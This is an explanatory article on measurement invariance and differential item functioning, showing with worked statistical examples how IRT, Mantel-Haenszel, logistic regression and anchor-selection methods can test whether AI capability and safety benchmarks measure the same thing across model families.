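# Measurement invariance and differential item functioning across AI model families

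## What does it mean for a test to measure the same capability in different AI models?

A test is measurement invariant across a set of groups when test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of passing each question or task, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists and educational testers developed the concept to check whether an exam works the same way for men and women, or for pupils in different countries. Researchers have begun to apply it to AI models, where the groups are usually model families, meaning models that share a developer, a base model or a training pipeline.

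Suppose two developers each test a model on the same 40 offensive cyber tasks, and each model passes 24. A reader can infer that the models are equally capable only if the tasks all depend on one attribute, such as the ability to exploit software vulnerabilities. Each task must also depend on that attribute in the same way for both models, and 40 tasks must be enough to keep luck from deciding the score. Equal capability would still not make the models equally dangerous, because danger also depends on how readily each model refuses an attacker's request and who can get access to it.

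### Dangerous-capability tests and the response matrix

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as by breaking into computer systems or making a biological or chemical weapon. Sang Truong and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University describe two of the best known in *Data*, a chapter of their textbook *AI Measurement Science* (2026). CyBench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver attacks a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of text. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, and uses hazardous knowledge as a proxy for hazardous capability. HarmBench is a different kind of test. It has 400 harmful requests that the model should refuse, so a high score is reassuring, not worrying as it is on CyBench.

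All of these tests produce a response matrix, which is a table with one row per model, one column per item (a single scored question or task), and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for a pass or a failure. In tests of AI agents, a row usually stands for a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its attempts. The ability estimated from that row partly reflects the scaffold, so two developers' models may seem different when only their scaffolds differ. Public matrices for hazardous capability are small. The collection described in *Data* has 8 rows for CyBench, and it includes the WMDP questions but no per-question results.

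The 60% in the example is the average of one row, and it discards the pattern of passes and failures. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in an earlier version of *AI Measurement Science*, note that two models with identical averages may excel at different things. A test is supposed to measure a construct, an attribute that nobody can observe directly. Another chapter, *Validity*, adopts a strict standard from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid for a construct only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in responses.

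### From ability to the chance of passing

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that link a test-taker's ability to the chance of passing each item. The simplest is the one-parameter or Rasch model:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the cell of the response matrix for model $i$ and item $j$, with 1 for a pass. The ability of model $i$ is $\theta_i$, the difficulty of item $j$ is $b_j$, and $e$ is about 2.718. The probability of passing depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, which equals the natural logarithm of the odds of passing and is measured in logits. A model passes half the time when its ability equals the item's difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is one logit higher, and 88% of the time when it is two logits higher. The same formula applies to a refusal test, but $\theta_i$ is then the tendency to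 refuse.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $a_j$, which sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

With $a_j=2$, a model one logit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time; with $a_j=0.5$, only 62%. The three-parameter model allows for guessing:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=c_j+(1-c_j)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

The parameter $c_j$ is the chance that a very weak model passes. On a question with four options it is about 0.25, and a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty then passes 62.5% of the time. For a capture-the-flag task it should be close to zero, because a model is very unlikely to guess the hidden string.

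The choice of formula affects the ability estimates for the two cyber models. Truong and Koyejo prove that under the Rasch model, the number of passes contains all the information in the responses about ability, so two models that each pass 24 of the same 40 tasks get the same estimate. Under the two-parameter model, their estimates may differ because passes on sharply discriminating tasks count for more.

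### The definition and where it came from

Measurement invariance adds a group label $G$, here the model family, and requires that it make no difference once ability is known:

$$P(Y\mid\theta,G)=P(Y\mid\theta)$$

The left side is the chance of a response given both ability and family, and the right side is the chance given ability alone. Wells (2021), in *Assessing Measurement Invariance for Applied Research*, compares this to an instrument that estimates the perimeter of objects. If a circle and a rectangle have the same true perimeter and the instrument gives a larger figure for the rectangle, its reading depends on shape as well as perimeter. Wells also notes that the comparison is inexact, because anyone can check a perimeter with a better instrument, whereas mathematical skill has no gold standard and analysts have to match test-takers on an imperfect estimate. The same holds for the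 ability to exploit software vulnerabilities.

Van der Linden's *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models* traces the two-parameter statistical model to Frederic Lord in 1952, who used a slightly different curve, and the three-parameter model to Allan Birnbaum in 1968. In 1980 Lord defined an item as unbiased if its curve, which plots the chance of passing against ability, is the same in every group. Gideon Mellenbergh stated the general condition in 1989, and Meredith proved in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* (1993) that it implies Lord's condition. That year Paul Holland and Howard Wainer published *Differential Item Functioning*, a standard reference for the item-by-item approach. Roger Millsap, who had worked with Meredith on the definition, combined the two traditions in a 2011 book.

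Meredith remarked that a test that is invariant between men and women may not stay invariant when an analyst divides each sex by age. Similarly, a test that works equally well for two developers' models as groups may still work differently for two base models from one developer.

### Differential item functioning and impact

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when models from different families have different chances of passing it despite having equal ability. Impact is a real difference in average ability between families, not a flaw in the test. A difference in raw pass rates between families can come from DIF, impact, or both.

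In an invented example, family A has 20 models, 5 with an ability of 0 logits and 15 with an ability of 1. Family B also has 20 models, but 15 have an ability of 0 and 5 have an ability of 1. All three items below follow the Rasch model and have a difficulty of 0 logits for family A.

| Item | Pass rate at ability 0 (A / B) | Pass rate at ability 1 (A / B) | Overall pass rate (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
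| Same difficulty for both families | 50% / 50% | 73% / 73% | 67% / 56% |
| One logit harder for B | 50% / 27% | 73% / 50% | 67% / 33% |
| Half a logit easier for B | 50% / 62% | 73% / 82% | 67% / 67% |

On the first item, family A does better by 11 points, and the whole gap is impact, because models of equal ability do equally well. On the second, DIF widens the gap to 34 points. On the third, the families' overall rates match, so an analyst who looked only at those rates would judge the item fair, even though it favours family B at both levels of ability.

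Both kinds of mistake are possible with whole tests too, as Martinková and colleagues (2017) show in *Checking Equity*, a tutorial on DIF for biology teachers. On a 20-item physiology test, men averaged 12.70 and women 11.92, a statistically significant gap, but none of three DIF methods flagged any items. Martinková and colleagues therefore treat the gap as a real difference in understanding. The evidence for that conclusion is a little weak, since only 246 men and 405 women took the test and the most demanding method needs about 500 people in each group. In a second, simulated data set, 1,000 men and 1,000 women had identical distributions of total scores, but two of the 20 items still functioned differently for the two groups.

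*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of an AI safety benchmark, makes the same distinction for refusal behaviour. One developer's models may be safer on average without any item showing differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF only if models from different developers that are equally safe overall still differ in their chance of giving a particular response.

An item that shows DIF can still be a good item. Martinková and colleagues describe a Czech entrance exam for medical school on which women did better than equally able men on a question about childhood illnesses, probably because women spend more time with children. The faculty kept the question because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses. DIF shows that an item draws on a second attribute that differs between the groups, and subject experts have to decide whether that attribute belongs to the construct.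 Suppose a cyber task requires fluency with one particular debugging tool. Security experts would have to decide whether that fluency is part of being able to exploit vulnerabilities, because statistics cannot settle it.

### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

Uniform DIF favours the same family at every level of ability. In IRT terms, the item has the same discrimination in each family but a different difficulty, so one curve lies to the right of the other and they never cross. The second and third items in the table are of this type. The shift is constant in logits but not in percentage points. The one-logit shift lowers the probability of a correct answer by about 23 percentage points for a model of ability 0, but by only about 3 for a model of ability 4.

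Non-uniform DIF arises when a task's discrimination differs between families. For example, a task might have a difficulty of 0 in both families but a discrimination of 2 in family A and 0.5 in family B. At an ability of −1, models from A pass 12% of the time and models from B pass 38% of the time. At an ability of 1, models from A pass 88% of the time and models from B pass 62% of the time. Averaged over a balanced set of models, the two families' pass rates are about the same. On a hazard test, the difference at high ability is more worrying because the strongest models could do the most damage. Some common detection procedures are poor at finding this pattern.

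The effect of DIF on a total score depends on whether the affected items all favour the same group. Wells calls DIF unidirectional when they do and bidirectional when some items favour each group, in which case the effects can partly cancel. In the example of the two cyber models, suppose all 40 tasks have a difficulty of 0 for the first developer's model, but 20 of them are one logit easier for the second developer's. The first model passes 60% of each half. The second passes 72% of the tasks that favour it and 48% of the rest, so it also scores 60% overall, although its ability is almost half a logit lower. If such items are also used to link one test to another, they distort the common scale too.

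### Four levels of invariance

Factor analysis approaches the same problem through correlations between scores. It assumes that a test-taker's score on an item is an intercept, plus a loading times the common factor, plus a residual:

$$x_{ij}=\tau_j+\lambda_j\xi_i+\delta_{ij}$$

The factor $\xi_i$ corresponds to ability, the loading $\lambda_j$ roughly to discrimination, and the intercept $\tau_j$ roughly to easiness. The residual $\delta_{ij}$ contains everything specific to the item, including error. Analysts test four conditions in order, each adding a requirement to the last.

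| Level | What must be equal across groups | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which factors | Saying that the groups share a structure, without comparing numbers |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Comparing how strongly the factor is related to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Comparing group averages |
| Strict | Also the variances of the residuals | Applying one cut-off to individuals on equal terms, according to Meredith |

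A test can pass the second level and fail the third. In Meredith's example, 86 women and 71 men took 12 cognitive tests. A model with the same loadings for both sexes fitted well. The fit became clearly worse ($p=0.002$) when he required the common factors to account for all differences between the sexes, as scalar invariance does. On some tests, one sex's advantage was larger than the shared abilities could explain. For model families, the equivalent would be a cyber suite whose tasks group in the same way for every developer's models, but where one developer's models score higher on some tasks than their shared abilities can explain.

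Psychometricians disagree about which level of invariance a comparison requires. Scalar invariance is the usual requirement for comparing averages. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026), for example, relies on it to justify comparing male and female students. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007) regard strict invariance as necessary for a construct to be comparable at all. Meredith and Teresi (2006) argue in *An essay on measurement and factorial invariance* that basic research may manage with less, but most uses that aim at fairness require strict invariance. If residuals vary more in one group, equally qualified applicants from different groups have different chances of passing a cut-off, and the same would be true of AI models and a capability threshold. Strict invariance is a less unusual requirement for pass/fail items than it looks, because Meredith argues that,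 under the usual assumptions, the same item curves hold in every group only if the continuous responses underlying the passes and failures are strictly invariant.

### Two models with the same score

The reader of the two 60% scores is comparing individual models rather than family averages, and for this even scalar invariance falls short. Invariance ensures that models of equal ability have equal expected scores. The reader wants the reverse, that models with equal scores have equal expected ability. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, derives the gap in expected ability between two test-takers with the same total score, one from group F and one from group R:

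$$\Delta=\kappa_F(1-\omega_F)+(\omega_F-\omega_R)\,C$$

Here $\kappa_F$ is how much F's average ability exceeds R's, $\omega_F$ and $\omega_R$ are the shares of each group's total-score variation that ability accounts for, and $C$ is the distance of the shared score from R's average, converted to units of ability. The gap is zero at every score only if the two groups have the same average ability and the same $\omega$.

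Suppose family F is one standard deviation stronger on average and $\omega$ is 0.80 in both families. If a model from each family gets the same score, the expected ability of the model from F is 0.2 standard deviations higher. With an $\omega$ of 0.95, the difference shrinks to 0.05. The difference arises because a middling score is more likely to reflect bad luck for a model from the stronger family and good luck for one from the weaker family. Sočan's formula assumes continuous item scores, so these figures are only a guide for pass/fail tasks. They suggest that a long and reliable test removes most of this problem, though it cannot do the same for DIF that mostly favors one family.

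### When IRT keeps its promise

IRT's great attraction is that item properties should not depend on who took the test, and abilities should not depend on which items they took. Benjamin Wright, in *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement*, compared this to height, since nobody who hears that a man is five feet eleven asks to see the yardstick. The Rasch model has this property because an item's difficulty cancels when we divide the odds that AI model $i$ passes it by the odds that AI model $k$ does, leaving $e^{\theta_i-\theta_k}$ for every item. This requires the item to be equally difficult for both models. If its difficulty is $b_A$ for the family of $i$ and $b_B$ for the family of $k$, the ratio becomes $e^{(\theta_i-\theta_k)-(b_A-b_B)}$, and the comparison depends on the item chosen. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, accordingly call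 invariance an aspiration that holds when the statistical model is correctly specified. Invariance also fails when items draw on several abilities and the analyst fits only one, or when the answer to one item affects the next. Truong and colleagues consider DIF especially relevant to AI because differences in architecture, training data and optimization make AI models far more varied than the people who sit a typical exam.

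## How is differential item functioning detected?

Methods for detecting DIF match models from different families on ability and then compare how often they pass each item. Analysts estimate ability from the test itself, using either the number of items a model passes or a fitted IRT model. The methods differ in how they match models and which kinds of DIF they can find. None of them can detect a disadvantage that affects every item equally, because it looks the same as lower ability.

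### The Mantel-Haenszel test

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published one of the oldest procedures in 1959 for studies of disease, and Holland and Thayer (1986) applied it to test items in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*. The analyst sorts test-takers into bands of similar ability, usually by total score, and then compares two groups' odds of passing the item (passes divided by failures) within each band. Testers call the baseline group the reference group and the other the focal group.

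In an invented example, 120 models attempt one cyber task. Each of three ability bands contains 20 models from family A (the reference group) and 20 from family B (the focal group).

| Ability band | A: pass / fail | B: pass / fail | A passes × B failures ÷ 40 | A failures × B passes ÷ 40 | A's expected passes | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 / 16 | 2 / 18 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 3 | 1.31 |
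| Middle | 12 / 8 | 8 / 12 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 10 | 2.56 |
| High | 18 / 2 | 16 / 4 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 17 | 1.31 |
| Total | 34 / 26 | 26 / 34 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 30 | 5.18 |

The common odds ratio pools the bands. With $p$ and $f$ for each family's passes and failures in band $k$, and $N_k$ for the number of models in the band, it is

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_k p_{Ak}f_{Bk}/N_k}{\sum_k f_{Ak}p_{Bk}/N_k}=\frac{7.2}{3.2}=2.25$$

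The odds of passing are therefore 2.25 times as high for a model from family A as for a matched model from family B. The ratio happens to be 2.25 in every band, but the gap is 20 percentage points in the middle band and 10 in the other two.

To test whether chance could explain the gap, the analyst works out how many passes family A would have if family made no difference. Each family supplies half the models in each band, so A should have half the passes, which comes to 3 + 10 + 17 = 30. It has 34. The variance in each band is

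$$V_k=\frac{n_{Ak}\,n_{Bk}\,m_k\,(N_k-m_k)}{N_k^2\,(N_k-1)}$$

where $n_{Ak}$ and $n_{Bk}$ are the numbers of models from each family and $m_k$ is the total number of passes. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|34-30|-0.5)^2}{5.18}\approx2.4$$

The 0.5 is a continuity correction, which accounts for passes being whole numbers. The p-value is about 0.12, so a gap at least this large would arise about one time in eight on a task with no DIF.

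Three bands are rather coarse, although *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* also used three in its audit of refusals. If A's models sit near the top of each band and B's near the bottom, some of the real ability difference remains after matching and is mistaken for DIF. Narrower bands reduce this problem but leave fewer models in each.

### Effect sizes and the ETS categories

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, converts the odds ratio to its delta scale:

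$$\Delta=-2.35\ln\hat\alpha=-2.35\times0.81\approx-1.9$$

A negative value means the item is harder for the focal group. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) gives the rules ETS uses to sort items into three categories.

- Category A (little or no difference) contains items whose delta is below 1.0 in absolute value or not significantly different from zero.
- Category C (the greatest differences) contains items whose delta is at least 1.5 in absolute value and significantly greater than 1.0.
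- Category B contains everything else.

A delta of 1.0 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.5, and a delta of 1.5 to about 1.9. The cyber task's delta is well past the size threshold for category C, but the task goes into category A because its delta is not significantly different from zero. The 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from about 0.9 to 5.6, which includes both no DIF and very severe DIF.

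If the pass rates stayed the same and the pool doubled to 240 models, the task would move to category B. With 480 models, it would reach category C if the analyst used a one-sided 5% test for the comparison with 1.0. An A rating from a small pool is therefore very weak evidence that a task works the same way for both families. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the rule for category C often misses DIF even when samples are large.

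ETS detects DIF with the Mantel-Haenszel test and describes it with standardization, as Dorans and Holland (1992) explain in *DIF Detection and Description*. Standardization averages the gap in pass rates across the bands, usually weighting each band by its share of the focal group. In the example, the average is (10 + 20 + 10) / 3, or about 13 percentage points. For a hazard test, this number is easier to interpret than an odds ratio, but the same shift in logits produces a smaller gap when most models nearly always pass or nearly always fail.

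### Logistic regression

Logistic regression replaces the separate bands with an equation for the chance $P$ of passing one item:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\beta_1X+\beta_2G+\beta_3XG$$

Here $X$ is the matching score and $G$ is 0 for family A and 1 for family B. A non-zero $\beta_2$ with no interaction indicates uniform DIF. The interaction term $\beta_3$ lets the gap between families vary with ability, so it detects non-uniform DIF.

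With the three bands coded −1, 0 and 1, this equation fits the counts in the example exactly. The slope $\beta_1$ is 1.79, $\beta_2$ is −0.81 and $\beta_3$ is zero. A test of $\beta_2$ gives a chi-square of 3.2 and a p-value of about 0.07. The p-value is lower than the Mantel-Haenszel one, mainly because this test has no continuity correction, but it is still above the usual 5% threshold.

The interaction term is needed to detect a task that separates one family's models more sharply than the other's. Suppose family A passes 2, 10 and 18 times in the three bands, while family B passes 8, 10 and 12 times. Family B's models do much better than family A's in the weakest band and much worse in the strongest. These differences cancel exactly in the Mantel-Haenszel calculation, which gives an odds ratio of 1 and no sign of DIF. The logistic test of the interaction gives a chi-square of 10.1, with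 a p-value of about 0.0015. The same 120 models were too few to confirm the uniform shift, but they are enough to detect this interaction because the difference at each end is so large.

Both methods usually rely on the total score, an imperfect substitute for ability. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, explain that under the Rasch model the total score contains all the information about ability, so matching on it is fair as long as no item has DIF. Holland and Thayer proved a version of this result, which Zwick (1989) discusses in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?*. But if items differ in discrimination, two families with different average abilities can have different pass rates at the same total score, even on an item without DIF.

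The practical effect may be modest. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study published by the testing organisation ACT, simulated tests with varying length, discrimination and ability, and found no unexpected rise in false flags. But gaps between AI model families can be much larger than gaps between groups of students, so the finding may not apply to AI models.

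A total score can also match models on the wrong ability. Zieky describes a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. People with equal totals are mostly equal in algebra, and the geometry questions may show DIF only because the groups differ in geometry. A cyber suite with 35 web-exploitation tasks and five cryptography tasks would have the same problem.

### IRT tests

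IRT methods estimate ability and item properties together, so they do not need the total score. To compare item properties across families, they need anchor items, whose difficulty and discrimination the analyst assumes are equal in every family. The usual procedure fixes the mean and variance of ability in the reference family and estimates them for the other families.

For a likelihood-ratio test, the analyst fits the model twice. The first fit requires the studied item to have the same difficulty and discrimination in both families, and the second allows them to differ. If the item has no DIF, twice the gain in log-likelihood follows a chi-square distribution in large samples, with two degrees of freedom when both properties may differ. Testing discrimination separately shows whether the DIF is non-uniform.

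A Wald test requires fitting only the less restricted model. It divides the estimated difference between families by its standard error. If a task's difficulty differs by 0.8 logits and the standard error is 0.46, the ratio is about 1.7 and the p-value is about 0.08. When the test covers difficulty and discrimination together, it also accounts for the correlation between their estimation errors. Frederic Lord's version of this test dates from 1980. A score test requires fitting only the restricted model, and checks how quickly the likelihood would rise if the restriction were relaxed.

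These tests can find uniform and non-uniform DIF and are less affected by errors in the total score, but they depend on the right response curve, good anchors and enough data to estimate each family's parameters. If capable models sometimes fail for reasons that the fitted curve leaves out, the poor fit may look like DIF.

*Detecting differential item functioning in presence of multilevel data* (Svetina Valdivia, Huang and Botter, 2024) compared Mantel-Haenszel and Wald tests in simulations with clustered test-takers, such as students within countries. With few clusters, few people in each and small DIF, all the methods had low power, but Mantel-Haenszel detected more of the DIF. Lord's test and a multilevel Wald test kept false positives lower. AI models also come in clusters, and the trade-off for them depends on how many models there are and how closely related they are.

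Some variants need less data. The multiple-indicator multiple-cause model treats family as a variable that can affect both average ability and individual items. In its usual form it assumes equal discriminations across families, so it misses non-uniform DIF. Residual methods fit one IRT model to all families and then compare the families' average errors on each item. This avoids estimating separate item parameters for a family with only 15 models, but the shared fit initially assumes that every item is invariant.

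### Multiple-group factor analysis

Multiple-group factor analysis starts from the whole test. The analyst tests the four levels of invariance in order, from configural to strict, and a clear loss of fit at any step is evidence against the level tested there. For pass/fail items, the model uses thresholds on an assumed continuous response instead of intercepts.

Factor analysis has the advantage of being able to find a difference in structure between families. For example, reverse engineering and web exploitation might form one factor in family A but two in family B. Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression might flag several tasks separately without showing that they belong together.

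Factor analysis is less useful for finding a single faulty item, since one bad item among 40 may hardly affect the overall fit. It also needs a lot of data, because 40 items have 780 pairwise correlations that the analyst must estimate within each family. If the analyst drops the equality requirement for a few items and keeps it for the rest, the result is called partial invariance. The items still held equal then serve the same purpose as IRT anchors and need the same justification.

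A failed invariance test also doesn't reveal why invariance failed. *Position* (2025), which argues against using human tests to evaluate AI, discusses a personality test that lacks invariance between humans and language models. Either the test is flawed, or personality works differently in language models, if they have personalities at all. If a hazardous-capability test lacked invariance, the result would need the same kind of interpretation.

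### Why a shift common to every item is invisible

Suppose every task is one logit harder for family B for a reason unrelated to the construct, such as a scaffold that handles B's tool calls badly. Under the Rasch model, the chance that a model from B with ability $\theta$ passes task $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-(b_j+1))}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-((\theta-1)-b_j)}}$$

The right-hand side is the chance that a model with ability $\theta-1$ passes the same task without DIF. The equality holds for every task and every model in the family. The whole response matrix is therefore equally probable whether the tasks are harder for B or B's models are weaker, and collecting more models or tasks does not help distinguish the two. The same algebra works in two- and three-parameter IRT models, because discrimination multiplies the whole gap between ability and difficulty.

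Matching on total scores does not avoid the problem. Take models that pass exactly one of two tasks. Under the Rasch model, the chance that they passed task 1 is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{b_1-b_2}}$$

If both items are one logit harder for models from family B, comparing models with the same total score won't reveal this disadvantage, because a model from B needs one more logit of ability to get the same total as a model from A.

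The spread of ability is also ambiguous if discriminations can differ. In the form $a_j\theta+d_j$, where $d_j$ is the item's intercept, halving every discrimination in B has the same effect as halving the ability of each of B's models. An analyst therefore has to fix both the position and the scale of B's abilities before comparing items.

The responses identify only how items differ relative to one another. Wallin and Huang illustrate this with five Rasch items. On the intended scale, three have no DIF, while the other two are 0.6 and 0.8 logits easier for the focal group. If the analyst wrongly anchors on item 5, the one with the 0.8 difference, every DIF estimate shifts by 0.8 logits.

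| Scale | DIF in items 1–3 | DIF in item 4 | DIF in item 5 | Focal group's average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | $\mu$ |
| Anchored on item 5 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | $\mu+0.8$ |

The two rows predict identical responses. In both, item 5 is 0.2 logits easier relative to item 4 for the focal group than for the reference group. The faulty item now appears unbiased, three good items appear biased, and the focal group appears more able than it is.

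For two groups with uniform DIF, a common shift is the only ambiguity when the test has at least three items and both groups are very large (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021, *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*). Knowing that one item is DIF-free would resolve this ambiguity.

The shift can cause trouble even if it affects only some items. Lyu, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Detecting Differential Item Functioning across Multiple Groups Using Group Pairwise Penalty*, describe a group whose results could be explained by either lower ability and an advantage on 40% of the items, or equal ability and a disadvantage on the other 60%. Statistical methods cannot distinguish these explanations without a further assumption, but information from outside the response matrix might help. In the scaffold example, an evaluator could rerun family B with a scaffold that suits it and see whether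 its results improve across all tasks.

### Choosing anchors and purifying the match

The choice of anchor can change the result a great deal. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) found strong evidence of DIF between two groups in an exam, but which items the Wald tests flagged depended heavily on the anchor. One remedy was to select an anchor from the data, using a measure of how unequal the resulting differences between items are. Using this rule amounts to assuming that a few items cause most of the DIF.

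Purification applies a similar assumption to the matching score. ETS runs a preliminary DIF analysis, removes the flagged items from the matching score and matches the test-takers again for the final analysis. Other procedures repeat these steps until the set of retained items stops changing. An item removed from the matching score can still stay in the test. It can even be free of DIF, since other items with DIF in the initial matching score may have caused it to be flagged.

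Anchor selection can produce a stable but wrong result. Suppose two of five Rasch tasks have no DIF and the other three are 0.8 logits harder for family B. A procedure that looks for the largest group of tasks with the same relative difficulty across families will choose the three harder tasks as anchors. The two tasks without DIF will then appear to favour B by 0.8 logits, and repeating the procedure will give the same result. Chen and colleagues also warn about masking, where some items with DIF hide the DIF in others, and swamping, where they make items without DIF appear to have it.

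Zwick's 2012 review found that purification improves detection when most DIF favours the same group, but can reduce it when DIF is balanced between groups, because the errors in the original total score already largely cancel. The review recommends purification when analysts know nothing about the likely pattern. That seems a sensible default for model families, because a problem with tools or prompts could well disadvantage one family on many tasks.

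Anchor length involves a similar compromise. A longer anchor links the families more precisely if its items are sound, but is more likely to include an item with DIF. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested this on simulated data for AI safety prompts, with languages as the groups. A known share of the prompts had DIF, and as that share grew, more of them ended up among the 40 selected anchors. In the realistic condition, the statistic still ranked prompts about as well as before, but fewer clean prompts were available.

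Other methods avoid choosing anchors in advance. Chen and colleagues choose the scale on which the sum of the absolute DIF effects is smallest. Under the Rasch model, this sets the median DIF effect to zero, and it gives the right answer whenever more than half the items are free of DIF. Lasso methods penalize DIF effects while fitting the IRT model, which pushes small effects to exactly zero. Bayesian methods can instead assume that all the effects are small, without requiring any to be zero. Alignment, which comes from factor analysis, selects the scale with the simplest pattern of differences. None of these assumptions comes from the responses, so it helps to check whether several of them lead to the same tasks being flagged.

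### Testing many items

At a 5% threshold, a suite of 40 tasks without any DIF would produce two false flags on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be 87%. The ACT study therefore warns that when only about 5% of items are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags may be false. A stricter threshold removes some false flags but also misses more real DIF.

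The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/40 = 0.00125. The p-value for the task with crossing curves, about 0.0015, is slightly too high to pass. *Checking Equity* recommends the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $r$-th with $0.05r/40$. The crossing task would miss the first cut-off, but if a second task also had a p-value below 0.0025, the procedure would flag both.

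Simulation can set the threshold as well. The HarmBench audit generated 5,000 response matrices without DIF, took the largest statistic from each, and used the 95th percentile of those values as its cut-off. This keeps the chance of any false flag near 5% if the fitted model describes the real responses well. The procedure accounts for correlations that the fitted model reproduces, but not for other reasons why related AI models might answer alike.

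None of these corrections accounts for choosing the anchor set from the same data. Purification and lasso methods search through the responses before testing, and ordinary p-values are not adjusted for that search. Refitting the chosen model without a penalty does not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues developed confidence intervals for their approach, which are valid only if its assumption is correct.

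### More than two model families

Five families form 10 pairs, so testing each pair on 40 tasks takes 400 tests. Choosing one family as the reference reduces the number, but then the other families are never compared directly. The choice can also affect which items have DIF, as Lyu and colleagues point out. Their alternative penalises differences between every pair of families:

$$\lambda\sum_j\sum_{m<n}\left[\min(|a_{jm}-a_{jn}|,\tau)+\min(|b_{jm}-b_{jn}|,\tau)\right]$$

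Here $a_{jm}$ and $b_{jm}$ are item $j$'s discrimination and sign-reversed intercept in family $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Suppose four families have $b$ values of 0, −0.1, 0.1 and 0 on an item that really has no DIF. With the first family as reference, the absolute differences sum to 0.2. Across all six pairs they sum to 0.6, so the penalty is more likely to pull the values together and make the item an anchor. The cap $\tau$ stops the penalty from growing once a difference is large, which reduces the tendency to underestimate severe DIF.

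*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) applies a many-group method to AI models. Zheng and Yang studied general-ability benchmarks and sorted models by name into five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral/Mixtral and Phi. They first estimated a multidimensional ability term without using the family labels. Holding that term fixed, they estimated a penalised effect for each family on each item, with the five effects on an item adding up to zero. They measured an item's DIF as the gap between its largest and smallest effects. They then kept the half of the items with the least DIF within each group of similar items, and ran three rounds of purification. Because the ability term is estimated first, it absorbs most of any disadvantage that a family has across a whole benchmark.

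Random group effects are useful when there are many groups and some are small. Chen, Asbury and colleagues, in *Assessing Differential Item Functioning (DIF) for a Large Number of Groups*, studied one listening question from an English test taken by people with 46 first languages. They fitted one logistic model to 14,611 responses instead of running 1,035 pairwise tests, and treated each language's deviation as a draw from a common distribution. The estimated standard deviation of uniform DIF across languages was 0.52 logits, and the slopes hardly varied. Groups ranged from 30 to 3,003 people, and this kind of model pulls estimates for small groups towards the average. The same approach could cover dozens of fine-tuned model lineages, but with only five families, the estimate of how much they vary would be very rough.

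## Why might the same task work differently for different model families?

A task can be harder for one model family than for equally able models from another because of the training data, the tokenizer, post-training or the way evaluators run the test. Some of these causes affect a single item and others affect a whole test. DIF methods can reveal only the causes that affect some items more than others.

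| Cause | Items it should affect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked test items | The leaked items | Documented for a behavioural experiment, plausible for public hazard tests |
| Practice on a test's format | Every item in that format | Documented for general ability |
| Tokenizer | Items with long numbers, code, notation or biological sequences | Documented for code, arithmetic and simple science questions, plausible for hazard tests |
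| Refusal | Items that sound most dangerous | Documented on hazard tests, mostly at rates below 5% |
| Willingness to guess | Hard multiple-choice items | Documented for factual knowledge, plausible for hazard tests |
| Framing | Items that share the framing | Documented for coding tasks described as safety research |
| Answer format | Every item with the same answer instructions | Documented on hazard tests, but the size is unknown |
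| Test set-up | Every item run with that set-up | Documented for a reasoning test, plausible for cyber tasks |

"Documented" here means that someone has observed the cause changing models' answers or scores, which is weaker than showing DIF. A difference in scores between families may simply be impact. Experiments that give the same models two versions of a task are more informative, because they compare each model with itself. If a new layout makes a task half a logit harder for family A and two logits harder for family B, the new version shows DIF relative to the old one.

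### Leaked items and practice on the format

If a test item and its solution appear in a model's training data, the model may pass from memory. Only the leaked items become easier, and only for families that trained on them. CyBench is exposed to this because its tasks come from past competitions, and competitors often publish their solutions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead tests Beam, an open-weight model, on 50 cyber challenges that the security-testing company Irregular has kept private. This rules out memorised solutions, though not practice on similar tasks.

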